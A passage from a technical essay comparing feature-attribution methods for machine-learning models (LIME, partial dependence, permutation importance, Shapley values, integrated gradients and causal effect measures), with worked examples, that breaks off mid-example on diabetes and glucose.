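In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on new data. LIME showed that one of its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier learned to use the word because of this correlation, but LIME detected its influence from the classifier's outputs when the word was removed.

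The criticism about correlations was aimed at a generalisation of LIME, which also fits its regression to altered inputs. How such a method alters the inputs affects whether it picks up correlations from the data.

#### LIME on a table of data

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) works out what the standard LIME software computes for tables of continuous inputs. By default, the software divides each input's values into four bins with equal numbers of records. To make an altered record, it picks a bin at random for each input separately and draws a value from within that bin. The regression uses only whether each value is in the same bin as the original.

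The inputs are independent in the altered records, even if they correlate strongly in the data. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that an input the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

If all altered records have equal weight and there are p bins, the coefficient for an input is

p/(p − 1) · (mean output with the input in its original bin − overall mean output)

This is closely related to the ACE. The first mean is an interventional expectation averaged over a bin, and the second is an AIE with LIME's own sampling as the intervention distribution. The leading factor, 4/3 by default, converts the difference from the overall mean into a difference from the mean of the other bins.

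For models that add up separate contributions from their inputs, the weights cancel, so the formula holds whatever the weighting. If the draws within each bin follow the data, LIME's coefficients for the running example are:

| Input | Lowest quarter of values | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −3.39 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 3.39 |
| b | 1.14 | −1.14 | −1.14 | 1.14 |
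| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIME avoids both errors that correlation makes. It attributes no effect to c because it samples c separately from a, and it detects b's effect because it uses bins instead of a straight line.

Independent sampling has a disadvantage too, because it removes correlations among the inputs that an intervention would preserve. In the model abc, setting b to β gives a mean output of 0.9β, because a and c stay correlated and their product averages 0.9. When LIME draws a and c independently, their product averages zero, so b gets a coefficient of zero if the samples are weighted equally.

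Garreau and von Luxburg also found that the coefficients can depend on settings that users rarely think about. In a linear model with evenly spread inputs, an input in the middle of its range had a clearly nonzero coefficient with four bins and a coefficient near zero with five, however strongly the model depended on it. They regard this as a defect, but it may be better to see it as a consequence of comparing with an average, since the ACE of a is also zero when a is 0. More worryingly, in a model of wine data, changing how quickly the weights fall with distance reversed the sign of a coefficient. They recommend weights that fall slowly, and consider the default satisfactory.

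Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly non-linear even close to the original input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered records and showing the result to the user.

### When correlation is the right tool

Correlation is appropriate for finding out what information the output carries. Suppose c is something people want to keep private. The model does not use c, but anyone who sees the output can predict c from it, and a linear prediction would account for 54% of the variance in c. Intervening on c would not reveal this leak.

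Some definitions of fairness are also about association. Demographic parity, for example, requires a model's output to be independent of a protected attribute such as race. If c recorded such an attribute, the model in the running example would violate demographic parity even though it never uses c. Dillon and colleagues add that a finance team forecasting revenue from subscriptions needs accurate predictions and can use any stable correlation, whatever its cause.

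The other reason to use correlational methods is that they may be the only option. Outside auditors often have a log of inputs and outputs but can't run the model. COMPAS, for example, is a proprietary score used in the US criminal justice system to assess the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica assumed that the score depended linearly on age and concluded that it depended on race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partially reconstructed the score and found that its dependence on age was apparently not linear. After they subtracted a nonlinear age component, the score no longer necessarily depended on race.

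As in the example with d, if a score follows a curve in age and the analyst fits a line, another variable associated with age can get credit for the part the line misses. Rudin and colleagues' age component is itself a hypothesis, so their result doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race. Running COMPAS on the same records with only race changed would show whether it used race as an input.

### Estimating effects from logs

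Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, apply methods from medicine and social science for estimating causal effects without an experiment. They take one input at a time and weight the records so that it no longer correlates with the other inputs in the weighted data. They then model the output as a function of that input.

In the running example, a is usually high when c is high. The method would give extra weight to the few records where c is high and a is not. If the weighting worked, the slope for c would fall from 1.8 to zero. If the second step fitted a straight line, the slope for b would also be zero, so weighting alone doesn't correct the error about b.

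The approach relies on four assumptions:

- **Consistency:** the output in a record with x = α is the output that setting x to α would have produced for that record.
- **No interference:** the output for one record doesn't depend on the inputs in other records.
- **No unmeasured confounding:** no variable missing from the log affects both the input and the output.
- **Positivity:** every value of the input can occur with every combination of the other inputs.

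The third assumption is usually the hardest to defend, and observational data cannot confirm it. But for a fixed model with no memory or randomness, the first three assumptions hold if the log contains all the model's inputs, because nothing else can affect the output.

The main difficulty is positivity, the requirement that the input's probability density be greater than zero. (Khademi and Honavar write "non-negative", which is true of every density.) In the running example, any combination of a and c is possible in principle, but when c is 2, a averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so only about one such record in 55,000 has a negative value of a. An ordinary log contains almost no evidence about what the model does there, and any estimate will depend on an assumption about the shape of the function.

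#### How well it worked

Khademi and Honavar tested six weighting methods on the synthetic data from the 2019 paper and say they used the same network. All six methods found significant effects for the first three inputs, with estimates for the third ranging from 0.54 to 2.26. Khademi and Honavar count this as a success because those three inputs determine the class in the data.

However, Chattopadhyay and colleagues had found that their trained network ignored the third input. If the two networks were the same, all six methods attributed influence to an input that the network did not use but that was correlated with the inputs it did use. This would be hard to avoid with these data, because the third value is almost never near 1 when the first two are near −1.

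In Khademi and Honavar's results, four of the six methods gave a significant effect to the last input, which is pure noise (p = 0.04), though they say that every method found effects for only the first three inputs. With nine irrelevant inputs and a 5% threshold, at least one false positive would occur about 37% of the time if the tests were independent.

They then studied a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, gender and 16 voice measurements. The six estimates for age fell between 15.2 and 16.8, but those for Jitter:RAP, a measure of variation in pitch, ranged from −4,804 to 23,826, and both extremes were statistically significant. Another input, Jitter:DDP, is by definition three times Jitter:RAP, so the log has essentially no records in which one changes without the other.

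Khademi and Honavar advise trusting an estimate when the methods largely agree. Disagreement is a reason to doubt the estimate, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all six methods use the same log and gaps in that log can affect them all.

They describe their approach as suitable whenever one can run the model on any input, but in that case one can use the direct method, which doesn't require positivity in the log. Estimation from logs makes sense only when one can't run the model.

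### What it means not to matter

Many of these disagreements arise because "this variable does not matter" has several meanings. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish five, which they call notions of null importance. The table applies them to three cases: c in the running example; x₁ in the model (x₁ + x₂)/2, where x₂ always equals x₁ in the data; and one input of the earlier logic gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, with each input set by a fair coin flip.

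| Notion | The variable does not matter if… | c | x₁, which has a copy | Input of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | it is independent of the output | matters | matters | does not |
| Conditional | it adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known | does not | does not | matters |
| Risk-based | leaving it out does not worsen the best possible prediction | does not | does not | matters |
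| Functional | changing it alone never changes the output | does not | matters | matters |
| Causal | setting it never changes the distribution of outputs | does not | matters | does not |

The correlational error about c is to mistake the marginal notion for the functional or causal one. With the copy, conditional measures can lead to the opposite mistake, because either input is redundant for predicting the output once the other is known, even though the model uses both.

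Raskutti and colleagues prove that the conditional and functional notions coincide when the inputs fully determine the output, no input is redundant given the others, and some technical conditions hold. A deterministic model's own output always meets the first condition. A test on logs of whether c adds information beyond a and b could therefore, in principle, show that the model does not use c. Their simulations support this. One method they tried, knockoffs, compares each input with a synthetic version that has the same correlations with the other inputs but no connection to the outcome. It gave the unused stand-in inputs scores of zero and separated relevant inputs from stand-ins better as the sample grew.

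The risk-based notion depends on which predictions are allowed. If only linear predictions are allowed, leaving out b in the running example does not increase the risk, so b does not matter in this sense.

A flat effect curve is a weaker condition than causal null importance because it concerns only the mean output. The effect curves of the earlier model g = ab are flat, but setting a to α gives the output a standard deviation of |α|, so a is causally relevant. Neither measure detects the gate's inputs, since setting either one leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. Raskutti and colleagues list the inputs of a very similar function as causally relevant, which contradicts their own definition.

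Another comparison of importance measures used 461 tumours of two types and a random forest that predicted the type from 300 molecular measurements. For the protein beta-catenin, the predicted probability changed sharply as the measurement varied, but the knockoff analysis showed no link with tumour type beyond what the other measurements already provided. One microRNA had a high knockoff score but a nearly flat effect curve. The results differ because knockoffs measure the relation to the actual tumour type, whereas the effect curves describe the forest's predictions. A ranking by ACE would therefore favour beta-catenin, which correctly describes the forest but doesn't establish that the protein carries unique information about the tumour.

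## Comparison with partial dependence, permutation importance, Shapley values and gradients

Many of the best-known ways of interpreting models, including partial dependence, permutation importance, gradients and the usual kind of Shapley value, involve changing inputs and computing what the model would then return. Geiger and colleagues accept that attribution methods "certainly measure causal properties". Khademi and Honavar write that methods other than their own, including feature scores and gradients, focus mainly on how a model's inputs correlate with its outputs. That is true of the measures in the previous section's first table, but not of the methods listed here. These methods differ from the average causal effect mostly in what they average over and what they compare the result with.

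### Partial dependence

Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence in 2001 to plot how a complicated model's output depends on one input. Partial dependence is the same as the direct method of estimating the interventional expectation, so a partial dependence plot is an estimated effect curve. Centring this curve by subtracting its mean over the intervention distribution gives the ACE with the AIE as its baseline.

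Partial dependence had already given a global view of any kind of model for 18 years when Chattopadhyay and colleagues presented their curves as a global perspective on the network that no other attribution method can provide.

Friedman's motive for using partial dependence wasn't causal. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, explain that partial dependence has two convenient properties. If a model adds a function of x to a function of the other inputs, the curve recovers the function of x up to an additive constant. If the model multiplies them, the curve recovers the function of x up to a constant factor. That factor can be zero, which is why both curves for the earlier model ab are flat. The conditional expectation has neither property.

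Zhao and Hastie also point out that Friedman's formula is the same as back-door adjustment, which Pearl published in 1993 for estimating the effects of interventions from observational records. The adjustment is valid for a real-world outcome only if the variables being averaged over include no effects of x and together block every "back-door" path between x and the outcome, which roughly means accounting for every common cause.

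Their example examines how air pollution affects house prices, using data on 506 areas of Boston. They assume that pollution doesn't cause any of the other recorded variables, such as the crime rate or the distance to the city centre, and that those variables block all the back-door paths. Under these assumptions, the partial dependence curve estimates pollution's effect on prices, not just on the model's predictions. They trained three kinds of model, and the curves suggested that prices hardly respond to nitric oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, then drop. They leave open whether the drop is causal or due to confounding that the data don't capture.

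In the ordinary case, the causal framing gives the same number as Friedman's average, but it also explains what the number means and when the formula fails. For example, Friedman's average gives the wrong answer for a forecasting network that takes its own outputs as inputs, but the definition E[y | do(x = α)] still applies. The framing also makes the choice of intervention distribution explicit. Using a curve that describes the model to draw conclusions about the world requires the same assumptions under either framing.

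### Permutation importance

Permutation importance replaces each record's value of x with the value from another record chosen at random, usually by shuffling the column, and measures how much difference this makes. The simplest version measures the mean squared change in the output.

In the running example f = 2a + b², shuffling a changes the output by 2(a′ − a), where a′ is the new value. The difference between two independent values of a has variance 2, so the mean squared change is 4 × 2 = 8. Shuffling b changes the output by the difference between two independent values of b², each with variance 2, so the mean squared change is 4. Shuffling c does not change the output.

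| Input | Mean squared change in output |
|---|---|
| a | 8 |
| b | 4 |
| c | 0 |

These are twice the variances of the effect curves under the inputs' own distributions, and the ranking is the same. Both results hold because the model adds up separate contributions. For the model ab, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, shuffling either input gives a mean squared change of 2, although both effect curves are flat. Permutation importance squares each record's change before averaging, so opposite effects can't cancel, but it loses the direction of the effect.

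#### Model reliance

The original version, which Leo Breiman proposed in 2001 for random forests, measures lost accuracy instead of changed output. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, build on it to define model reliance:

model reliance = expected loss with x switched between records / expected loss with the original records

The loss measures error against the true outcome, such as the squared error. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling x doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that scrambling x leaves it unchanged. Ratios below 1 can occur if the model has the direction of a relationship wrong. The estimate of the numerator averages over all pairs of different records instead of using a single random shuffle.

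Suppose the true outcome in the running example is the model's output plus independent noise with variance 1. The squared loss is 1 with the original records, 9 with a switched, 5 with b switched and 1 with c switched, so the model reliances are 9, 5 and 1. If the noise had a variance of 4, they would be 3, 2 and 1. The model and each input's influence on its output are the same in both cases, but the ratios for a and b fall because the model predicts the outcome less well. Fisher and colleagues also consider subtracting the original loss instead of dividing by it, which gives 8, 4 and 0 whatever the noise variance.

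Even the difference can miss an input that drives the output. If a bad model returns a, and a has nothing to do with the true outcome, shuffling a doesn't make the predictions any worse. The model reliance is then 1, even though a is the only input that affects the output. Model reliance misses this effect because it measures how much the model's accuracy depends on an input, while the ACE measures how much the input changes the output.

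A different approach is to remove an input, retrain the model and see how much accuracy falls. Fisher and colleagues object that this compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either model relies on the input. With a noise variance of 1, shuffling a raises the loss from 1 to 9, but retraining without a would raise it only to 1.76, because the new model could use c as a substitute.

This substitution is also why their main proposal is to report the range of model reliance across all models that predict nearly as well as a chosen one. Someone content with a loss of 1.76 could use 2a + b², whose reliance on c is 1, or 1.8c + b², whose reliance on c is about 4.7. An ACE of zero for c is correct for the first model but does not describe the second. They applied the idea to COMPAS by studying models that predict its scores well, and concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them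 are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion requires assuming that at least one of the well-performing models relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised his values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Each participant's share is how much the proceeds rise when that person joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which people could join.

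To explain one prediction, one treats the inputs as the people and the output as the proceeds. Let v(S) be the model's mean output when only the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the others are averaged out. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over all n! orders, and S is the set of inputs that come before i in each order. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the mean prediction.

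The ACE corresponds to one of the terms averaged in a Shapley value. If input i comes first and the other inputs are averaged out without regard to its value, its contribution is E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − E[y], the ACE with the no-intervention baseline. The terms in which i comes later include its interactions with other inputs. For the model y = ab, where a and b are independent with mean 0, the ACE of a = 3 is 0 whatever the record's value of b. In a record with a = 3 and b = 5, a contributes 0 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 7.5, as is b's.

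Shapley values take more computation than an average causal effect (ACE). A single ACE requires setting only one input, whereas exact Shapley values for 20 inputs require a separate average for each of about a million subsets. Software therefore usually samples the subsets or the orders in which inputs are added.

#### Two ways to remove an input

"Averaged out" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify a distribution for the missing inputs. The conditional rule draws their values from records that match the known inputs, while the marginal rule draws them from all records, whether or not they match. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes these as by far the most common choices in practice.

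We take a record from the running example with a = 1 and c = 1. The input b is independent of a and c and doesn't interact with them, so we can leave it out.

| | Conditional rule | Marginal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean output with neither known | 1 | 1 |
| With only a known | 3 | 3 |
| With only c known | 2.8 | 1 |
| With both known | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value of a | 1.1 | 2 |
| Shapley value of c | 0.9 | 0 |

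Under the conditional rule, a contributes 2 if it comes first but only 0.2 if it comes after c, because knowing c already implies that a is probably high. These average to 1.1. The input c contributes 1.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.9. Under the marginal rule, a contributes 2 and c contributes 0 in either order, and these scores equal the ACEs under the inputs' own distributions.

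SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, now uses the marginal rule by default. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) notes that SHAP's creators originally proposed the conditional rule and mentioned the marginal one as a practical approximation to it.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the theory was wrong. Their main evidence is the kind of result in the table, where an input that the model ignores gets credit. Shapley values guarantee zero credit for an input that never changes v, but under the conditional rule, learning c changes v even though the model never uses c. Janzing and colleagues worried that other researchers would try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional distribution more accurately, and would make its explanations worse.

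They also ran simulations with linear models, and the marginal rule had much smaller errors. This was inevitable because they defined the correct score for an input as its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is what the marginal rule gives for a linear model. The simulations therefore illustrate their argument but don't add to it. Someone who thinks that c deserves credit for carrying information about a would reject that definition of the correct score.

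*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) agrees, arguing that drawing one input conditionally on another has the same consequence as adding a causal arrow between them, so the conditional rule introduces effects that don't exist.

#### The reply

The standard objection to the marginal rule is that it evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. Combining a = 1 with values of c from other records produces pairs that seldom or never occur and that the model was not trained to handle. The ACE has the same problem, which the next section discusses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both rules are seriously flawed, the conditional rule because it needs an additional model of how the inputs relate to one another.

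In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional rules depends on the purpose, and they give an example for each. In the first, a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and rejected applicants want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a model on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set the top-ranked features to their averages, one after another, and recorded the predicted risk of default. The predicted risk fell far more when they used the marginal rule's rankings, because the conditional rule often gave high ranks to features that had little or no effect on the model's prediction.

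In the second example, a biologist wants to know which genes determine the response to a cancer drug. The example uses real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, but simulates the response by adding up 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise. The fitted model is a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional rule recovers more of the 40 genes because it also assigns importance to dropped genes that are correlated with the ones the model kept.

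The loan example seems to favor the marginal rule by construction, since setting some features to their averages while leaving the others alone is an intervention on the model's inputs. But the applicant also wants to know the effect of such an intervention, at least on the model's output. The gene example is a less persuasive case for the conditional rule. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, the marginal rule could divide credit among those genes too. Anyone who cares more about the genes than the model can therefore fit a different model and keep the marginal rule.

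*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also holds that each rule answers a different question. It recommends the marginal rule for explaining a model and the conditional rule for explaining the larger system the model belongs to, and adds a third rule for cases where we know how the inputs cause one another. What drives a model's output is a question about the model, so this view favours the marginal rule and, for the same reason, the ACE over the conditional expectation.

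In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several versions of Shapley values. The version they found clearest draws every missing input independently, as LIME does for tabular data. It produces even less realistic inputs than the marginal rule does, so there may be a trade-off between clarity and realism.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of a model at a record is the set of slopes of its output with respect to each input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues interpret a slope as a kind of individual causal effect, which they define as the output for one record with x set to α, minus the output for the unchanged record. If α differs from the recorded value by a tiny amount, dividing the effect by that amount gives the slope.

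In the running example, the slopes are 2 for a, 2b for b and 0 for c. A slope correctly describes the effect of a tiny change but can be a poor guide to a larger one. For example, the slope for b is zero when b is 0, although raising b to 2 would add 4 to the output.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, deals with this by averaging slopes along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual record. The score of input i is

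(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫ (slope for i at x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

with t running from 0 to 1. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends.

The next table compares the methods on a record with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1. The output is 6 and the mean output is 1.

| Measure | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Integrated gradients, reference of all zeros | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
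| Shapley values, marginal rule | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley values, conditional rule | 1.1 | 3 | 0.9 | 5 |
| ACE, inputs' own distributions | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| ACE, uniform on [−2, 2] | 2 | 2.67 | 0 | 4.67 |

Only the conditional rule gives c any credit. The methods otherwise differ only in the score for b, because they use different baselines or, in the gradient's case, measure a slope instead of a difference.

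#### A model that multiplies

The methods give different results when inputs interact. In the earlier example of y = ab, with (2, 2) as the reference, the integrated gradients score for a = 3 depended on b because the slope of y with respect to a is b. On the path from (2, 2) to (3, 5), b rises steadily from 2 to 5 and averages 3.5. Since a rises by 1, its score is 3.5. On the path to (3, 100), b averages 51, so a's score is 51.

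Suppose a and b are independent and both average 2. The mean output is 4 without intervention and 6 when a is set to 3, so the ACE of a = 3 is 2 in both records.

| | (3, 5) | (3, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Output minus 4 | 11 | 296 |
| ACE of a | 2 | 2 |
| ACE of b | 6 | 196 |
| Left over | 3 | 98 |
| Integrated gradients for a | 3.5 | 51 |
| Integrated gradients for b | 7.5 | 245 |

The ACEs don't add up to the whole difference. The remainder is the interaction, (a − 2)(b − 2), which comes from both inputs being high at once. Integrated gradients splits this equally, giving each input 49 of the 98 in the second record. So for this model the two methods differ only in the interaction, which the ACE omits.

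In the second record, changing a alone by one unit has an effect of 100, and none of these numbers equals that. A score of 51 is halfway between 100 and 2, where 2 is the effect of changing a while b is at its reference value.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that "the entire change in y" comes from b and not from a. This is true of the difference between the two records, but integrated gradients was applied to each record with (2, 2) as the reference. The problem is that choice of reference. With (3, 5) as the reference for (3, 100), a scores 0 and b scores 285, which is the answer they wanted.

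#### Choosing between the answers

Sometimes people need the scores to add up. If a credit model scores an applicant 40 points below average, a list of reasons that accounts for 25 of those points leaves 15 unexplained. Integrated gradients and Shapley values account for the full difference, but they divide interactions between inputs by a rule that nothing in the model determines. The ACE is more useful to someone who wants to know what a given value of an input does across the whole population, such as a regulator checking how a credit model treats applicants aged 25. The simplest way to find the effect of one proposed change to one record is to make the change and run the model.

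### Head-to-head tests

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the ACE with integrated gradients in two experiments. They chose integrated gradients because it satisfies nearly all the formal properties that researchers had proposed for attribution methods.

The first used the synthetic sequences from the previous section, whose first three values reveal the class. For an example sequence, the two methods scored those values as follows:

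| Position | ACE | Integrated gradients | Predictions changed by replacing the value, out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1,956 |
| Second | 0.72 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Third | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The third row supports the ACE. Integrated gradients gave the third value a clearly positive score, but replacing that value with noise changed no predictions and left the average test error the same to five decimal places.

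In the first two rows, the ACE was higher for the second value, but replacing the first changed about 200 times as many predictions. Integrated gradients ranked the two values correctly by that standard. However, the average test error rose slightly more when the second value was replaced, so the experiment doesn't settle which value matters more.

Two details also weaken the third row. The researchers displayed only positive scores, so a displayed zero could be a negative score. The replacement test counts only changes of class, but a network's output can change without changing the class, especially when the other two values are enough to identify it.

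They blame the mistake on the strong correlations among the inputs, but this explanation can't be right as it stands, because integrated gradients uses only the network, the record and the reference. Once the network is trained, correlations in the data cannot affect the score. The score would be zero if the network's slope for the third value were zero all along the path, so a positive score implies, numerical error aside, that the third value affects the output somewhere between the reference and the record. The network may well ignore this value on typical sequences and respond to it on the unusual ones along the path, in which case both methods were right, but about different inputs.

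The second experiment used the NASA flight recordings. The ACEs differed starkly between the slippery-runway flight and the normal one, while the integrated gradients maps did not. This was a visual comparison of two flights whose correct attributions were unknown.

The experiments show that, in one network with an independent check, the ACE can avoid giving credit that integrated gradients gives. They are too few to establish that the ACE is generally better, and they compare it with only one other method.

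### Later benchmarks

Reddy and colleagues later included the ACE in a larger comparison on one synthetic dataset and three public ones: fuel consumption of cars, a simulated lung cancer network and measurements of proteins in cells. They calculated each input's true causal effect and reported each method's typical error, averaged over the inputs. The table also includes causal Shapley values, a variant that uses knowledge of how the inputs cause one another.

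| Dataset | Integrated gradients | ACE | Causal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Cars | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Lung cancer | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Proteins | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

The ACE beat integrated gradients on three of the four datasets, though on the protein data the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. The ACE beat causal Shapley values on two.

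However, the benchmark measured error against the total causal effect, which includes any effect that passes through other inputs. An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so a method could describe the network perfectly and still have a large error. The benchmark therefore tests whether a network and an explanation together recover the causes in the data, rather than whether the explanation identifies what drives the network's output.

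*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) has a similar limitation. On synthetic data, its method and causal Shapley values closely matched the true effects of inputs that no other input causes, while ordinary integrated gradients and conditional Shapley values fell well short. This is roughly what one would expect when the true effects include indirect ones, because only the first two methods use a causal graph of the inputs.

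Saha and colleagues evaluate methods without knowing the true effects. They set the inputs that a method rates as unimportant to zero and measure how much the network's output changes, which should be little if the method is good. On their synthetic dataset, eight of the nine methods they compared, including integrated gradients, Shapley values and permutation importance, got the same score. The scores differed on real data, but the comparison didn't include the ACE.

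Intervening on the model and checking whether the attributions match the results is the closest thing to a fair test. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares Shapley values, integrated gradients and two simpler scores with the effects of directly changing features extracted from inside a language model. Most of the apparent links between the scores and the measured effects disappeared after correction for the number of tests. Methods that agreed with one another were no more likely to agree with the measured effects. Scores for individual examples retained some information about the direction of an effect, but averaging the scores removed it.

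That last result is a reason for caution about the ACE too, since it is an average. More generally, agreement among several attribution methods is weak evidence that any of them is right. When running the model is practical, a few direct interventions on the inputs in question are a better check than a second method.

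## Inputs that cause or constrain one another

Overwriting one input in every record gives the interventional expectation only if setting that input would leave the distribution of the other inputs unchanged. Chattopadhyay and colleagues make this assumption about pixels, where it is plausible. It is false when one input causes another, as often happens in medical or economic data tables. Even when the assumption is true, overwriting an input can produce combinations of inputs that never occur.

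### Combinations that never occur

In the running example, f = 2a + b², records with a = 2 have an average c of 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Setting a to 2 in every record does not change c. A record with c = −2 therefore keeps that value, which is almost nine standard deviations below the 1.8 average. That record is extreme, but in about 69% of the altered records, c is more than three standard deviations from that average.

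None of this matters for 2a + b², because we know the formula. But training fits a network only to the records it receives, and two networks can agree on those records and differ everywhere else. Suppose training had produced this function instead:

2a + b² + 10 · max(0, a − c − 2)

The extra term is zero unless a exceeds c by more than 2, which happens in about four records in a million, so no ordinary test would distinguish the two functions. But setting c to −2 in every record makes the extra term average 4, so the effect curve for c falls from about 5 at c = −2 to 1 at c = 2.

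The curve correctly shows what the network would return. That matters if an attacker could enter any numbers, but the curve misleads anyone who wants to know how the network treats actual cases. Apley's accumulated local effects are safer for that purpose. The method changes c only slightly in each record, averages the resulting changes in output among records with similar c, and adds up these averages along the range of c. For the function above, this gives c an almost perfectly flat curve.

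Some combinations of input values are impossible by definition. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) gives the example of a model that receives a country's population, GDP and GDP per capita. Doubling GDP per capita while holding the other two fixed produces values no country could have, but the model will still return a number. The obvious remedy is to set only population and GDP, and calculate GDP per capita from them.

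### Direct and total effects

Now suppose that c causes a in the world:

a = 0.9c + noise

where c has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.19. The inputs then have exactly the same joint distribution as in the original example, where a hidden common cause produced both. More records would not help to tell the two situations apart, but changing c has different consequences in each.

If someone types a new value of c into the model, a does not change and the mean output is 1. If someone changes c to γ in the world, a becomes 0.9γ on average. The model then receives the new a, and its mean output is 1.8γ + 1.

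The flat curve shows the direct effect of c, with the other inputs left as they were. The sloping curve shows its total effect, which includes the changes c causes in other inputs. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income but ignores job training. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses training needs the direct effect, which is zero. An applicant deciding whether to take a course needs the total effect, which is positive if the course raises income.

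The direct effect seems the better default for measuring what drives the model's output, because the total effect also depends on a process outside the model. The exception is when that process is part of the system under study, as with the forecasting network that receives its own earlier predictions as inputs.

### Causal dependence plots

Loftus and colleagues draw separate curves for the direct, indirect and total effects. They start with a structural causal model of the inputs and add the trained model to it as one more equation. The total effect of c then takes four steps:

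1. For each record, work out the noise. If c = 1 and a = 1.2, the noise in a is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.
2. Set c to the new value, say 2.
3. Recompute the inputs downstream of c, keeping the record's own noise. Here a becomes 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1.
4. Run the model on the new record, and average over all records.

If b is 0, this record's output rises from 2.4 to 4.2. Leaving out the third step gives the direct effect, and the output stays at 2.4. Recomputing a but restoring the old value of c before running the model gives the indirect effect. The output is again 4.2, because the model does not use c.

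Loftus and colleagues prove that leaving out the third step gives the ordinary partial dependence plot. Partial dependence therefore always shows a direct effect on the model's output, even when inputs cause one another.

Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. In one simulation, parental income P runs from 0 to 1.5, school funding is 2P³ plus noise, and graduates' starting salary is funding minus P² plus noise. Raising income from 0 to 1.5 directly lowers salary by 2.25, but it also raises funding by 6.75, so the total effect is a rise of 4.5. With funding held fixed, a random forest trained to predict salary from income and funding predicted higher salaries as income rose, although the true direct effect is negative. A plot of the forest's direct effect described the forest correctly but would have been a poor guide to how income affects actual salaries.

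### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Shapley values require a rule for averaging out the inputs that are not yet known. do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, use the interventional expectation:

v(S) = E[y | do(S = s)]

One sets the inputs in the group S to their actual values, lets the inputs downstream of them respond, and leaves everything upstream alone.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. The marginal rule ignores education's effect on seniority. The conditional rule includes that effect, but it also changes the distribution of ages, even though education doesn't affect age. do-Shapley values include the effect on seniority without changing the distribution of ages.

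The earlier record has a = 1 and c = 1, and b is again left out. If c causes a, setting c alone gives a mean output of 2.8, and the scores are 1.1 for a and 0.9 for c, as under the conditional rule. If a causes c, or a hidden cause produces both, the mean is 1 and the scores are 2 for a and 0 for c, as under the marginal rule. The records and the model are identical in all three cases, so the scores depend on a causal assumption that we can't confirm from the records.

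Computing these values is laborious because n inputs form 2ⁿ groups, and the older approach derives a separate formula for each group and trains models to estimate its terms. Parafita and colleagues instead fit one causal model to the data and use it to simulate every intervention. They also skip redundant groups. If A affects the output only through B, setting both gives the same result as setting B alone. Skipping these groups removed up to about 90% of them in sparse random graphs, but it saves nothing when every input feeds directly into the output, as in most networks.

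#### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, are interested in the real outcome instead of a particular model. In their example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and some patients eat breakfast before a blood test:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + noise

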